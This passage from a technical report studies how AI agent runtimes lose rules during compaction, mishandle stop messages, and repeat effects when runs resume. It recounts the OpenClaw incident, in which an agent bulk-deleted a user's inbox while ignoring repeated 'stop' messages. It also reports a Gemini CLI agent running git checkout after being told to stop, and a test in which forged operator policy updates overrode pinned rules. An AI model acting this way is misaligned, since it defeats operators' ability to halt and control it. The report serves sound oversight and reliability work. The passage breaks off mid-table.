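Compaction can also lose the record of what the agent has done. In a July 2026 study, Chen, Chen and colleagues examined bugs that appear only when the runtime mishandles a particular response from the model. They started with 32,373 reports about Codex, Gemini CLI and the toolkits LangChain and CrewAI, narrowed these to 3,037 with enough discussion to analyze, and identified 255 such bugs by hand.

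In one of them, a Codex agent had edited several files in a Java project when the runtime compacted the conversation. The summary left out the edits. The agent then drew up a new plan and waited for the user, as though it had just started. The edits were still on disk, where the agent could have found them, but it didn't look. No warning appeared, so the user had to compare the conversation with the files to discover what had happened.

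Of the 255 bugs, Chen and colleagues classed 108 as silent errors, in which the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong. Most of the silent errors had nothing to do with memory. Only 11 of the 255 bugs arose from an overlong context. Six of those caused a crash, which the user would notice, and four, including the Java case, were silent. Counts of bug reports can't show how often compaction loses work.

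Operators need to check for lost rules differently from lost work. The files or mailbox folders show what the agent has already done, but they don't record a rule typed into the conversation, so an agent that has lost the rule can't recover it from them.

### Putting the rules back

Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, is to have the runtime copy the rules into a separate store that compaction doesn't touch. After each compaction, the runtime inserts the rules word for word into the new context and checks that they are there. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation.

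Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. In a test, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in an uncompacted conversation. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the store did not cause violations.

Pinning the rules failed when a recent message was disguised as a policy update from the operator that replaced them. Violations then rose to 17%, and labeling the rules as not overridable by any message lowered this only to 10%. The model receives the rules and the fake update as text in the same context and can't reliably distinguish their sources. Chen concludes that real changes to the rules need to arrive outside the conversation.

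The method also works only for rules that someone has stated explicitly. If an operator has rejected the agent's last three attempts to archive personal letters but never said "leave personal letters alone", there is no sentence to pin.

Someone or something also has to decide which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model for this. It reads only the user's messages and adds any constraint to a list, which the runtime attaches to each summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the constraints. In one test, the model under study had to choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that didn't. Compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

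Repeating a rule to the model does not enforce it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted email without permission in 13 of the 100 sessions. In Chen's main experiment, no agent broke a pinned rule. The results differ possibly because some of the inbox summaries had changed the task to deleting promotional mail, which conflicted with the rule. For deletions, enforcing a permission rule in code is safer than any reminder.

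### Rules that never load

Putting a rule in a file mostly protects it from compaction, but the operator then depends on the runtime to load the file. In one of Yan's episodes, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in subfolders of a project, a documented feature, and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there. The runtime loaded those rules only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool. But in auto mode, the runtime's instructions told the agent to prefer shell commands for reading and writing. The agent followed these instructions, so the rules never reached the model.

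One of those commands put a null byte, an invisible character that doesn't belong in text, into a document. The damaged document went into version control and then into the backups. The user noticed days later, when the version-control software began treating the document as a binary file, and restoring the backup brought back the null byte too. Another report reproduced the cause in a controlled demonstration, but the demonstration does not show that the agent would have avoided the bad command if it had received the rules.

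Yan counts this as unclear enforcement because the loader worked as designed. According to the June 2026 manual, subfolder rules load when the agent reads files in that subfolder. But to see the problem, the user would also have had to know that reading files through a shell command didn't count, and that auto mode favored shell commands.

By October, Anthropic had changed rules tied to particular files so that they also loaded when the agent used its writing or editing tools on those files, or displayed a single file with a common shell command. The manual doesn't list shell commands that change a file without displaying it among the triggers for these rules, so a similar gap may remain.

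Even a careful operator can overlook other loading rules. Many projects keep shared instructions in AGENTS.md, which Claude Code reads by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A personal CLAUDE.local.md counts as a CLAUDE.md, so if a developer adds one to record their own preferences, Claude Code stops reading the team's shared rules for that developer. As of June, the runtime also loaded only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's main notes file, whichever came first, at the start of a session. The agent could save a note below that point and the operator could see it in the file, but the model started each session without it.

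Claude Code's /context command lists the rule files that have been loaded, so an operator could use it to spot a missing AGENTS.md. It would not have helped the user with the subfolder rules, because those files load on demand and, according to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, don't appear in the list. A hook that records each instruction file as it loads, with the time and the reason, is more reliable, but the operator has to set it up before the run.

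## What happens when the operator says stop?

An operator may assume that typing "stop" is enough to halt an agent that is breaking a rule. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta objected three times while an agent deleted her email, but it continued. Her post about it had close to 10 million views within two weeks, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

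### Summer Yue's inbox

The researcher, Summer Yue, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it messages from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox". Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she gave it her personal inbox too. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

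The personal inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction at that point. A small inbox may never fill the context window, so during her weeks of success the instruction probably never had to survive compaction.

The agent started to delete mail in bulk. It labeled one command "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Futurism's *Safety Last* places another command between the last two messages, with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue ran to the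 Mac mini and killed all its processes.

When Yue confronted the agent afterward, it replied that it remembered her rule, had violated it, and had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The reply is weak evidence that the rule was still in its context window during the deletions, because Yue's message had just brought up the missing approval. The agent added that it had saved a new rule to its memory, but that rule (show the plan, get approval, then act) was still only a written instruction.

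Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* reports no public session logs and no postmortem from OpenClaw. The compaction explanation is therefore Yue's own, though the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues makes it plausible.

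### What a runtime can do with a message that arrives mid-run

A model reads text only when the runtime calls it, so a message that arrives while a tool is running has to wait. The runtime can hold the message until the run ends, combine it with other waiting messages, add it to the next model call, or abort the run. OpenClaw offers all four as modes named followup, collect, steer and interrupt. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that operators can choose a mode for everything, for one channel such as Discord, or for a single session.

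Suppose the agent has requested three deletions of 300 newsletters each, to run one after another. While the first is running, the operator writes "don't delete any more of these".

| Mode | First deletion | Second and third deletions | When the model receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followup | Finishes | Run | After the run ends, in a separate turn |
| Collect | Finishes | Run | After the run ends, together with other waiting messages |
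| Steer | Finishes | The runtime skips them | After the first deletion, within the same run |
| Interrupt | The runtime aborts the run | Do not run | At the start of a new run |

The operator loses 300 newsletters in steer mode and at most 300 in interrupt mode. In followup or collect mode, the operator loses at least 900, because the agent may request more deletions before the run ends.

Collect mode waits for half a second of quiet and then merges the messages into one turn. It keeps messages from Discord and Telegram separate, so on those channels it works like followup. By default, a session holds up to 20 waiting messages. Beyond that, OpenClaw drops the oldest and keeps short summaries of them, so if an operator sends many messages, the model could receive only a summary of an early objection.

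OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes two cases in which steering doesn't stop a requested tool call. If the agent requests the three deletions in parallel, the runtime launches them together and skips none. If it requests them in sequence, the first deletion always starts, because the runtime doesn't check for new messages until one of the requested calls has begun. An operator who objects just before the first deletion therefore still loses 300 newsletters.

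For each tool call it skips, the runtime gives the model a placeholder result stating that the tool did not run. The model then reads the operator's message and picks the next action. It can request the same deletions again because it receives the message only as text. OpenClaw warns that a request to stop in ordinary language, whether queued or steered, does not confirm that the agent has stopped. Seeing the message in the chat also does not mean that the runtime has used it yet.

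OpenClaw's web interface lets the operator interrupt a running tool without ending the run. Clicking the "Send now" link on a waiting message interrupts the tool, so the model gets the message sooner. The link appears only for tools that can stop safely. If the agent was just waiting for a command it had started in the background, clicking the link ends the wait, but the command keeps running.

In a group chat, the person who objects may not be the one who started the run. By default, OpenClaw lets a second participant's message join the run, and the run keeps the first person's permissions. If Alice is allowed to have the agent delete files and Bob isn't, Bob's message can still influence what it deletes. An administrator can turn this off, but then Bob's "don't delete that" normally waits for a separate turn, without any notice, while Alice's run continues.

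### Whether Yue's messages reached the model

OpenClaw's default mode was collect on January 3, 2026, according to its *Command Queue* (2026). At some point since then, OpenClaw changed the default to steer, so collect was probably, but not certainly, the default when Yue's agent deleted her mail. Yue could have chosen another mode.

A few messages bypassed the queue and aborted the run in every mode. Besides the command "/stop", OpenClaw recognized six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The code change in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the earlier test ignored capital letters and surrounding spaces but otherwise required the whole message to match one of the words, which none of Yue's messages did. "STOP" would have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" and "stop!" would not.

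OpenClaw released version 2026.2.24 on February 25, two days after the date in the AI Incident Database. It made "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" abort the run. The first draft of the change still rejected "do not do that", but the beta version added that exact phrase, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). These three phrases are the objections in Yue's screenshot. The notes don't mention her, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The release also accepted variants such as "please stop", punctuation at the end, and stop words in several other languages.

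The runtime still compares the whole message with a list, so "stop the weekly report", which is an ordinary task, doesn't abort whatever the agent is doing. But "please stop deleting my email" was not on the February list, so the runtime would have treated it as an ordinary message too. An operator in a hurry is likely to write something like that, as they would to a colleague.

The default and the stop words suggest that Yue's messages waited in a queue while the agent worked, but neither her settings nor her version of OpenClaw is public. In the screenshot, the agent issues further commands and doesn't respond to her messages. That fits a queue, but it could also have happened if the runtime had steered the messages into the run and the model had carried on anyway. A single long command, such as the loop mentioned in the agent's comment, could also have delayed a steered message. It can't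 be the whole explanation, because the agent started at least one new command after she had objected twice.

Faster delivery might have saved some of the mail if the messages were waiting, but only an abort would have helped if the model had received them and ignored them. The session log would show which happened, because her words would either be in the prompt before the later commands or not.

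Any of Yue's messages would have aborted the run in interrupt mode, so if her session was in collect mode, she made a mode error. Someone texting an agent from a phone is unlikely to notice the error, because a sent message looks the same in the chat whatever the runtime does with it.

### What an abort covers

In OpenClaw, "/stop" ends the current run, clears the session's waiting messages, and stops any sub-agents, which are helper agents that the main agent has started. The reply gives the number of sub-agents stopped. The current version cancels the waiting messages before it aborts the run. If it aborted the run first, the next message could start new work in a session that the operator was trying to shut down.

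OpenClaw can also use Codex or Claude to do the work, and each handles steering differently. For Codex, OpenClaw collects messages until no new ones have arrived for half a second, by default, and then sends them as a batch. Codex reads the batch at its next model call and chooses which tools to run in the meantime. It rejects steering during a code review or a compaction that the operator started by hand, so the message waits until that work ends.

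Claude accepts text during a run but holds images until a later turn. Its scheduling determines whether the text joins the current answer or starts another one. Either way, a tool that is already running continues. Anthropic documents the same behavior for Claude Code.

In all three products, an ordinary message normally doesn't interrupt the running command. To halt a deletion, an operator needs a separate control, such as Escape in Claude Code or "/stop" in OpenClaw. Even these stop only what the runtime controls. For example, Escape doesn't cancel a Claude Code loop that repeats at a fixed interval, and neither control restores mail that the agent has already deleted.

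### Canceling work on another server

Many of an agent's tools run on computers the operator doesn't control. Runtimes use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call such tools. Suppose the operator presses stop after the agent has sent a mail service a request to delete 1,200 newsletters. The runtime can end its own loop immediately, but it can only request that the mail service cancel the deletion.

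Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), from the July version of the standard, says a server that receives a cancellation request should stop the work and send no result. But the server may ignore the request if it has already finished or if the operation can't be canceled. If a result arrives anyway, the runtime should disregard it.

The operator may therefore be unable to tell whether a cancellation succeeded or came too late. If the mail service stopped after 200 deletions, it sends nothing. If it had already deleted all 1,200 and sent its confirmation, the runtime discards the confirmation. In both cases the screen may show only that the operator requested a cancellation, which is all the standard recommends displaying, so the operator has to check the mailbox.

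Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional MCP extension for long jobs. The server can answer a tool call with a task number instead of a result, and the runtime uses that number to check on the job later. The server alone decides whether to do this. It must acknowledge a request to cancel the task, but it does not have to stop the work. The task may still finish normally, and the runtime may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation request. If the runtime does delete it, nobody on the operator's side will learn how the job ended unless they look at its effects.

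Agents can also hand work to other agents. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is an open standard for doing this between agents from different companies. An agent that receives a job under A2A may not be able to cancel it, and the standard defines a specific error for that case. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the manual for software that sends cancel requests, explains that success is not guaranteed because the job may have finished or may not support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method*, which covers Google's version of the request, tells developers to expect no more updates about the job if cancellation is supported. A lack of updates would not prove that the other agent has stopped, since a job that can't report its progress sends no updates either.

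### Does closing the window stop anything?

The operator's screen connects to the runtime, and the runtime connects separately to its tools. Closing a chat window breaks the first connection, but it stops the agent only if the runtime depends on that window. Yue's runtime was on the Mac mini, so closing the chat on her phone probably wouldn't have stopped the agent.

MCP reversed its rule for the second connection in 2026. Under the November 2025 version, a server was not supposed to treat a lost connection to the runtime as a cancellation, because connections can drop at any time. To cancel, the runtime was supposed to send an explicit message (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 version requires servers that communicate over the web to treat a lost connection as a cancellation. Tools that run as local programs still need the explicit message.

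| What disconnects | What happens to the work |
|---|---|
| A chat or terminal connected to OpenClaw | A run that OpenClaw has accepted can continue |
| The operator's laptop, during a Claude Code cloud session | The session continues |
| The terminal, during a Claude Code background session | A loop waiting for its next check continues |
| The runtime, from a web tool under MCP's November 2025 rules | The tool should carry on |
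| The runtime, from a web tool under MCP's July 2026 rules | The server must treat the call as canceled |
| The runtime, from a server running an MCP task | The runtime can reconnect and check on the task |

A brief network failure could therefore leave a deletion running under the older rules but cut it off partway under the newer ones. The operator would need to know which version the connector follows, and the connector may not follow either correctly. *Request handlers not cancelled when transport connection closes unexpectedly*, a bug report by aramesh7, describes MCP server software that detected a lost connection but still worked on the requests until they were complete. The report is mainly about wasted computing resources, but the same fault would let an unwanted deletion finish.

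### Stops that worked only briefly

Sometimes an agent stops when told to, but the operator is no better off. One person in Yan's study saw Gemini CLI making edits they had not requested and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, then ran "git checkout", a command that can replace files with their last recorded version, to undo its changes. It did not first check for unsaved work, which the command could also have erased.

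The agent had responded to "STOP" by deciding to clean up after itself. A typed stop is a new instruction to a model that is still running, so the model can respond with another action. An abort ends the run, so the operator can inspect the files before anything else changes.

In another case, a user of the Codex desktop app stopped a stalled compaction. The user's next message started compaction again, presumably because the context window was still almost full.

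A third person reviewed a safety block in the same app and pressed "Continue". The logs record 15 identical terminations. The last eight attempts each lasted between four and eight seconds and made no tool calls. The button started the run again without removing the block, and the operator could only find this out by trying.

An error message can also mislead an operator. In a Codex case, one part of the software reported an error after another part had already completed the change. The operator had good reason to think the change had failed and to retry it, but the retry created duplicate work.

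Yan recorded how well people's interventions worked in all 30 episodes.

| Result of the intervention | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Contained the problem fully | 6 |
| Contained it partly | 8 |
| Did not contain it | 8 |
| The person did not intervene | 5 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Only six of the 22 interventions with a known result fully contained the problem. The other 16 can't all be counted as failures of the stop button, because a stop button can't prevent an action that has already finished. Only nine of the 30 people noticed the problem while the action was under way, so at least 13 of the 22 interventions came from people who noticed afterwards and were limiting the damage.

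Yan's selection criteria also favored failed interventions, since someone who pressed Escape before the agent did anything serious would have had nothing to report. Still, the figures show that an operator can intervene without regaining control, so Yan wants agents to confirm a stop and distinguish completed actions from canceled ones.

In the reports that describe what people did next, people relied less on the agent to follow instructions and more on mechanisms they could inspect. One person added a hook that checks everything a sub-agent writes before the write happens. Others turned off, or planned to turn off, a feature whose effects they couldn't predict. Most reports end with such a workaround, so Yan could not tell whether the new habits lasted.

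## What happens when a paused or crashed run continues?

When an agent's run continues after a crash, or after an operator answers its question, LangGraph and several other toolkits replay part of the work, which can repeat its effects. Operators will naturally expect the run to continue from the exact point where it stopped, and some manuals encourage this belief. LangChain's page on durable execution opens with the claim that a workflow can "resume exactly where it left off".

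### How one approval can charge a card twice

A LangGraph workflow consists of steps called nodes, and each node is an ordinary function. To pause for a person, the function calls `interrupt()`. Suppose a developer writes this step for an online shop:

```python
def handle_order(state):
    charge_card(state["customer"], 20)
    approved = interrupt("Ship this order?")   # the run pauses here
    if approved:
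        ship(state["order"])
    return {"shipped": approved}
```

The agent reaches this step, charges the customer $20 and pauses to ask the operator whether to ship. When the operator answers, LangGraph runs the function again from its first line, so it charges another $20 before it reaches the question again. This time `interrupt()` returns the operator's answer instead of pausing, and the function finishes. The second charge happens even if the answer is "no", in which case the customer pays $40 for an order that doesn't ship.

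LangGraph pauses a run by ending the function that called `interrupt()`. The call raises an exception, the signal programs normally use for errors, and LangGraph catches it, saves the workflow's data and waits. The saved data don't include the function's position in its code, so LangGraph can continue only by calling the function again. LangChain's guide to interrupts warns that the runtime "restarts the entire node from the beginning", but it also describes the run as "suspended at the exact point where interrupt is called", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the function resumes from that point.

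A step with several questions restarts from the beginning after every answer. If it asks three, a charge placed before the first question runs four times. LangGraph also matches answers to questions only by order, which can send an answer to the wrong question. For example, a step might ask "Archive the receipts?" only if there are receipts, and then ask "Delete the newsletters?" The operator answers yes to the first question. If a mail filter moves the receipts before the step restarts, the step skips that question, applies the stored yes to the second one, and deletes the newsletters. LangChain therefore tells developers never to skip a question conditionally.

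A developer can also disable the pause by accident. Programs often contain code that catches any error and carries on. If such code surrounds `interrupt()`, it catches the exception before LangGraph does, and the run doesn't pause.

LangChain advises developers to put the charge after the question or in a separate step. They can also wrap the charge in a LangGraph task, so that the runtime reuses the saved result instead of charging again. Even then, a run that fails after the charge but before LangGraph records it can charge a second time, unless the payment company accepts an idempotency key.

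The answer can be out of date by the time the run continues. A price or stock level that was correct at 3 a.m. may have changed by 9 a.m., so LangChain tells developers to read such facts again after a long pause. The operator sees only a question and two buttons, and can't tell whether the developer followed any of this advice. Pressing a button may repeat a payment, depending on the order of lines in a function the operator has probably never read.

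### Developers who ran into the restart

Developers have trouble with the rule too. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Anthony described a team that found duplicate lines in its logs after every resume. Some of the team's steps also had an opening part that was meant to run exactly once, so that a person could verify the work. Anthony had found the rule in the manual but felt that splitting each step in two was "ceremony forced by the runtime", and asked whether a step could detect that it was being resumed. The reply was that the rerun is "the contract" and there is no supported way to detect it. An internal flag exists, but it also switches on when the runtime retries a step after an error.

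Another developer's five-step workflow, A to E, failed at C. In *Can we resume from the checkpoint and continue running*, they asked how to continue from C instead of restarting from A.

A duplicate after a resume can have a cause other than the restart. In *Twice execution of agent when using the interrupt*, a developer called neel describes an agent that produced two messages after each resume, although neel expected it to carry on "just like it was never interrupted". The first reply pointed to the restart rule, but neel already knew the rule and had made that step safe to repeat. The workflow turned out to have two separate routes to the agent's step, and it followed both.

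### What the manuals promise

LlamaIndex Workflows, another toolkit for building agents, has two ways to wait for a person. *Human in the Loop* recommends using one step to ask the question and another to receive the answer. A developer can instead call `wait_for_event` in the middle of a step, but LlamaIndex warns that the code before the call will run again and must be safe to repeat.

CrewAI, which runs teams of agents ("crews") and fixed sequences of steps ("flows"), makes a stronger promise. An early version of CrewAI's *Checkpointing* said that developers could restore a crew, flow or agent after a failure and "resume without re-running completed work". By November 2026, CrewAI had reworded this to "Completed tasks are skipped". The table shows what each promise would mean for the $20 charge.

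| Where the developer put the charge | What the manual leads the developer to expect on resume |
|---|---|
| LangGraph, above the question in the same step | A second charge |
| LangGraph, in an earlier step or a task | No second charge |
| LlamaIndex, above `wait_for_event` in the same step | A second charge |
| LlamaIndex, in the step before the one that receives the answer | No second charge |
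| CrewAI, in a completed task | No second charge |

A developer who moves a workflow from CrewAI to LlamaIndex can therefore go from a promise that the charge won't repeat to a warning that it may, without seeing an error message. The approval button may look the same to the operator in both.

These promises also depend on the runtime having saved its progress. LangGraph has three settings for when to save. With "sync", it saves each step's progress before starting the next. With "async", it saves while the next step runs, so a crash may come before the save finishes. With "exit", it saves only when the run ends, fails with an error or pauses for a person, so if the machine crashes mid-run, the work since the run began isn't saved. Microsoft's Agent Framework saves a checkpoint only after every component in a round of work has finished, so a crash during a round leaves no checkpoint of the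 work some components had already done in that round. If an automatic save fails in CrewAI, the runtime logs the failure and carries on, so the newest checkpoint may be older than the operator thinks.

A restored run can also lack some of its safeguards. In August, a CrewAI page described a checkpoint as containing "everything CrewAI needs" to recreate a run. By November, the page had a section on what a restore does not bring back, including guardrails (checks on an agent's output) written as code. A restore does keep guardrails written as text, although code is normally the safer place for a rule. CrewAI warns about this when it writes the checkpoint, which may be days before anyone restores it.

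### Six properties of a reliable resume

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, August 2026) tests whether five toolkits work as documented. It first defines six properties that a developer needs to know about before adding a pause ahead of payments or deletions. The examples in the last column were added for this report.

| Khan's name | What it requires | What a violation could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the progress on record | The agent starts over from its original data |
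| Effect exactly-once | An effect does not repeat, however often the run stops and resumes | The customer pays twice |
| Fork determinism | If someone returns to a question and answers it differently, the new answer decides what happens | The operator changes yes to no, and the agent acts on the yes |
| Checkpoint validity | The runtime refuses to save data in the wrong format | The runtime saves a damaged list, and nobody can open the run later |
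| Consume-once | One answer lets the run continue once, and a repeated delivery of it does nothing | A phone sends "approve" twice, and the agent pays twice |
| Recovery determinism | From identical records, the runtime always makes the same choice about what to skip | One restart repeats a refund, and another from the same record doesn't |

Code can run again without violating these properties, as long as its effects aren't repeated. A runtime can go back through finished steps and read each result from its records instead of doing the work again.

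A runtime that never resumed a run would satisfy all six, because it would never repeat or misread anything. Khan therefore also requires that a run can eventually finish.

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose the runtime receives "yes" to a question that someone has already answered "yes". The message may be an accidental duplicate from a bad connection, which the runtime should ignore. Or the operator may have deliberately gone back to run that branch again, in which case the runtime should act. If the message is identical in both cases, the runtime can't tell them apart, so any fixed rule will be wrong in one of them. Guessing at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases. Khan concludes that the message has to indicate whether it is a retry or a new decision.

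Khan checked the six properties with the method Rushby used on the autopilot. A model checker searched every state of a simplified runtime with three steps and found that all six properties held. They also held in a version with ten steps and 7.4 million states. This shows that a runtime could satisfy all six at once, but not whether any existing toolkit does. Khan also added faults resembling those in real toolkits, one at a time. For a runtime that starts over after a crash, the model checker found a violation in four states: the agent completes step one, the machine crashes, the runtime starts over, and the agent completes step one again.

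### Testing without a model

To find that out, Khan wrote 47 tests that call each toolkit's own functions for pausing, saving and resuming. A typical test performs an effect in one step, asks for approval in the next and then resumes, sometimes after a crash. Simple code replaces the language model, so a test normally gives the same result every time. Khan can therefore attribute a repeated effect to the runtime rather than to the model's choices.

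Khan caused some of the crashes by triggering errors in the code. For the important cases, Khan also had the operating system kill the process at a fixed point, such as just after it saved a result, and then resumed the run in a new process.

Khan counted effects separately from the toolkit's own records, in many tests using a database on disk that the toolkit did not control. A runtime that repeats a payment may also overwrite its record of the first one, so its own data can look correct even though a separate count shows two payments.

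### What repeated and what didn't

The table shows what happened to work that had finished before the run stopped. All the versions date from July 2026.

| Toolkit and situation | Written promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9, after an approval | Finished steps don't repeat | They didn't repeat |
| LangGraph 1.2.9, after a crash | Finished steps don't repeat | They repeated |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, with separate steps | The manual recommends this pattern | Finished steps didn't repeat |
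| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, with `wait_for_event` | Earlier code in the step repeats | It repeated |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, restored from a checkpoint | Finished work doesn't repeat | It repeated |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1, after a crash inside a step | The run can resume | It could not resume |

The first row is consistent with the double-charge example. Khan put the effect in a step that finished before the question, as LangChain recommends, and LangGraph did not repeat it. An effect placed before the question in the same step still repeats. Khan's earlier paper *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that work placed before an approval ran twice in two runtimes that share one design, while three other frameworks kept the completed work.

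After a crash in Khan's test, LangGraph repeated a step even though it had already saved the result. According to the manual, LangGraph saves these results so that "you don't re-run the successful nodes". The test has two steps and five storage operations, and Khan killed the program after each operation in turn. After each of the first four, LangGraph resumed the run but repeated finished work. After the fifth, the run was already complete. The results were the same whether LangGraph kept its records in memory, in a file or on a database server.

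An operator who has approved hundreds of requests without seeing a duplicate could easily conclude that resuming is safe. That experience is good evidence about resuming after an approval, but it is no evidence about resuming after a crash. Like the beliefs of the experienced 737 pilots, the operator's belief may hold every day until something rare happens, in this case a crashed run.

CrewAI's error was harder to see. In Khan's test, the first step adds 1 to a total and the second adds 10, so a correct run ends at 11. CrewAI saved a checkpoint after the first step, and then the second step failed. When Khan restored the checkpoint, CrewAI reset the total to its starting value and ran the first step again, so the run still ended at 11. Only the separate count of effects showed that the first step had run twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while CrewAI's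 own data looked correct, and the operator would have had to check with the payment company to find the second charge.

Another CrewAI feature, `@persist`, saves a flow's data after each step. It also reran the finished step but kept the saved total, so the run ended at 12 and the error was visible. Khan doesn't call this a broken promise, because CrewAI's manual doesn't specify whether `@persist` repeats steps.

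pydantic-graph repeated nothing after a crash inside a step, because it rejected the file it had saved and could not continue. This protects against double payments, but somebody then has to work out by hand what the agent had already done. The crash has to come in the middle of a step to cause this. Since an agent's steps can take minutes and the gaps between them are short, most crashes would probably come there.

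LangGraph also saved damaged data instead of rejecting it. Khan had a step put an empty value into a list meant to contain only text. No error appeared if this was the run's last step, but if another step followed, the run failed there and LangGraph's own functions for reading the run stopped working. LlamaIndex and pydantic-graph rejected bad data immediately, as did AutoGen AgentChat, a toolkit that returns its saved state for the developer to store.

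### What worked

Waiting for approval was the most reliable part. In each of the three toolkits that can wait for a person's answer, Khan killed the program during the wait, and the question survived every time. The earlier effect and the approved action each happened once, the latter after the answer arrived. An operator who leaves a question unanswered overnight can be fairly confident that a restart won't lose it, as long as the developer has set up storage that outlasts the program.

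LangGraph also silently ignored a second copy of an answer after the run had finished, whereas pydantic-graph reported an error. A LangGraph operator who presses "approve" again may therefore not learn that the second press had no effect. The protection against duplicates works when answers arrive one after another, but Khan found that it fails when several programs deliver answers at once.

For comparison, Khan ran a similar workflow on DBOS, a durable execution engine. Such engines record each step's result in a database and use the record to rebuild a run after a crash. DBOS passed every test Khan gave it, including recovery after the program was killed, but it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's storage to process an answer. That delay may not matter to a person who took six hours to reply, though it could matter to a company handling many approvals. Effects outside the database,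 such as a card payment, still need an idempotency key.

### Changing an answer

LangGraph lets a developer return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, which LangChain calls time travel. An operator who used a feature built on this to change an earlier approval from yes to no would expect the new answer to take effect.

Khan paused a LangGraph run, noted the checkpoint and answered "true", then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "false". LangGraph gave the outcome for "true" both times, without an error. All five versions Khan tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, did this.

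Khan repeated the test with real agents, running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 20 times each on two machines. The second answer did not take effect in any of the 80 runs. In an earlier trial with a real model, the agent's tool recorded the value 10 after the first approval. The second approval changed the decision, but the agent repeated its first reply word for word, and the tool ran again with 10. In the online shop, an operator who approved a $10 refund and then went back to refuse it could cause a second $10 refund.

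LangGraph saves the new answer, but when it prepares the step, it first looks for an answer already on record and uses that one. A better model wouldn't prevent this, because the runtime chooses the answer before the model is involved. Khan argues that the rule has a good purpose, since it makes an accidental repeat of the same answer harmless, but it also makes the runtime ignore a deliberate change.

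Khan used this explanation to predict the results of further tests and recorded the predictions before running them. The predictions included that three different answers to the same question would all produce the outcome of the first, and that answers to two separate questions would each take effect normally. Both of these were correct, which makes the explanation more convincing than if it only fitted the failures already known.

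Khan first tried changing how LangGraph saves answers, which did not help. Hiding the old answer whenever someone deliberately returns to a checkpoint fixed the problem. LlamaIndex and DBOS passed the test without repair.

A forum thread, *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*, shows that developers do want to change an answer. One reply, apparently about LangGraph's JavaScript version, suggests labeling the new answer with the question's identifier, or first editing the saved data to create a new branch. When Khan labeled the new answer this way in the Python version, LangGraph still used the old one.

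### How far to trust these results

Khan is a single independent researcher who also wrote the repair that the paper proposes. The test code was still private when the paper appeared, though reviewers could request access. The tests ran on more than one machine, but Khan or the same team set them up. The paper discloses that someone once produced a second machine's result file by copying and renaming the first machine's file. Khan added a check for identical timestamps to catch this. Khan deserves credit for the disclosure, but it is also a reason to want someone else to run the tests.

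Earlier bug reports from other people support Khan's findings about how LangGraph handles changed answers and damaged data, and about CrewAI repeating steps. LlamaIndex's own documentation describes its repetition. But Khan found no earlier report of LangGraph repeating finished work after a crash, or of pydantic-graph failing to resume, so Khan's is the only evidence for those two findings.

The tests also don't measure how often operators encounter these problems. They use short workflows built to expose a fault, and their effects are database entries, not real payments. The 80 runs show that the fault appears reliably when someone changes an answer, but they don't measure how many people do that. Khan tested CrewAI's flows but not its crews, so the promise that a crew skips its completed tasks remains untested.

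All the toolkits have changed, or may have changed, since July. LangChain's manual now refers to LangGraph 1.2.12 and still describes restarting from the beginning of the step. CrewAI's release notes for versions 1.15.3 to 1.15.20 list no fix for the repeated steps. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) mentions usage tracking and text encoding for checkpoints in version 1.15.21, released in September. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) shows that CrewAI had reached version 1.15.45 by November 24. Version 2 of pydantic-graph removed the saving feature.

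An update can also introduce a fault in how runs resume. According to public bug reports, some releases in LangGraph's 1.1 series repeated finished work even after an ordinary approval. Version 1.2.9 did not do this. A team can test its own version by having the agent add a line to an outside file, killing the program after that step has finished, resuming the run and counting the lines.

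## What does rewinding restore?

Resuming continues a run from a saved point, and rewinding returns it to one. An agent's work changes at least four things, and an undo button can restore one of them without restoring the others. An operator who rewinds after a mistake may wrongly expect everything to return to how it was.

| State | What it includes | What it takes to go back |
|---|---|---|
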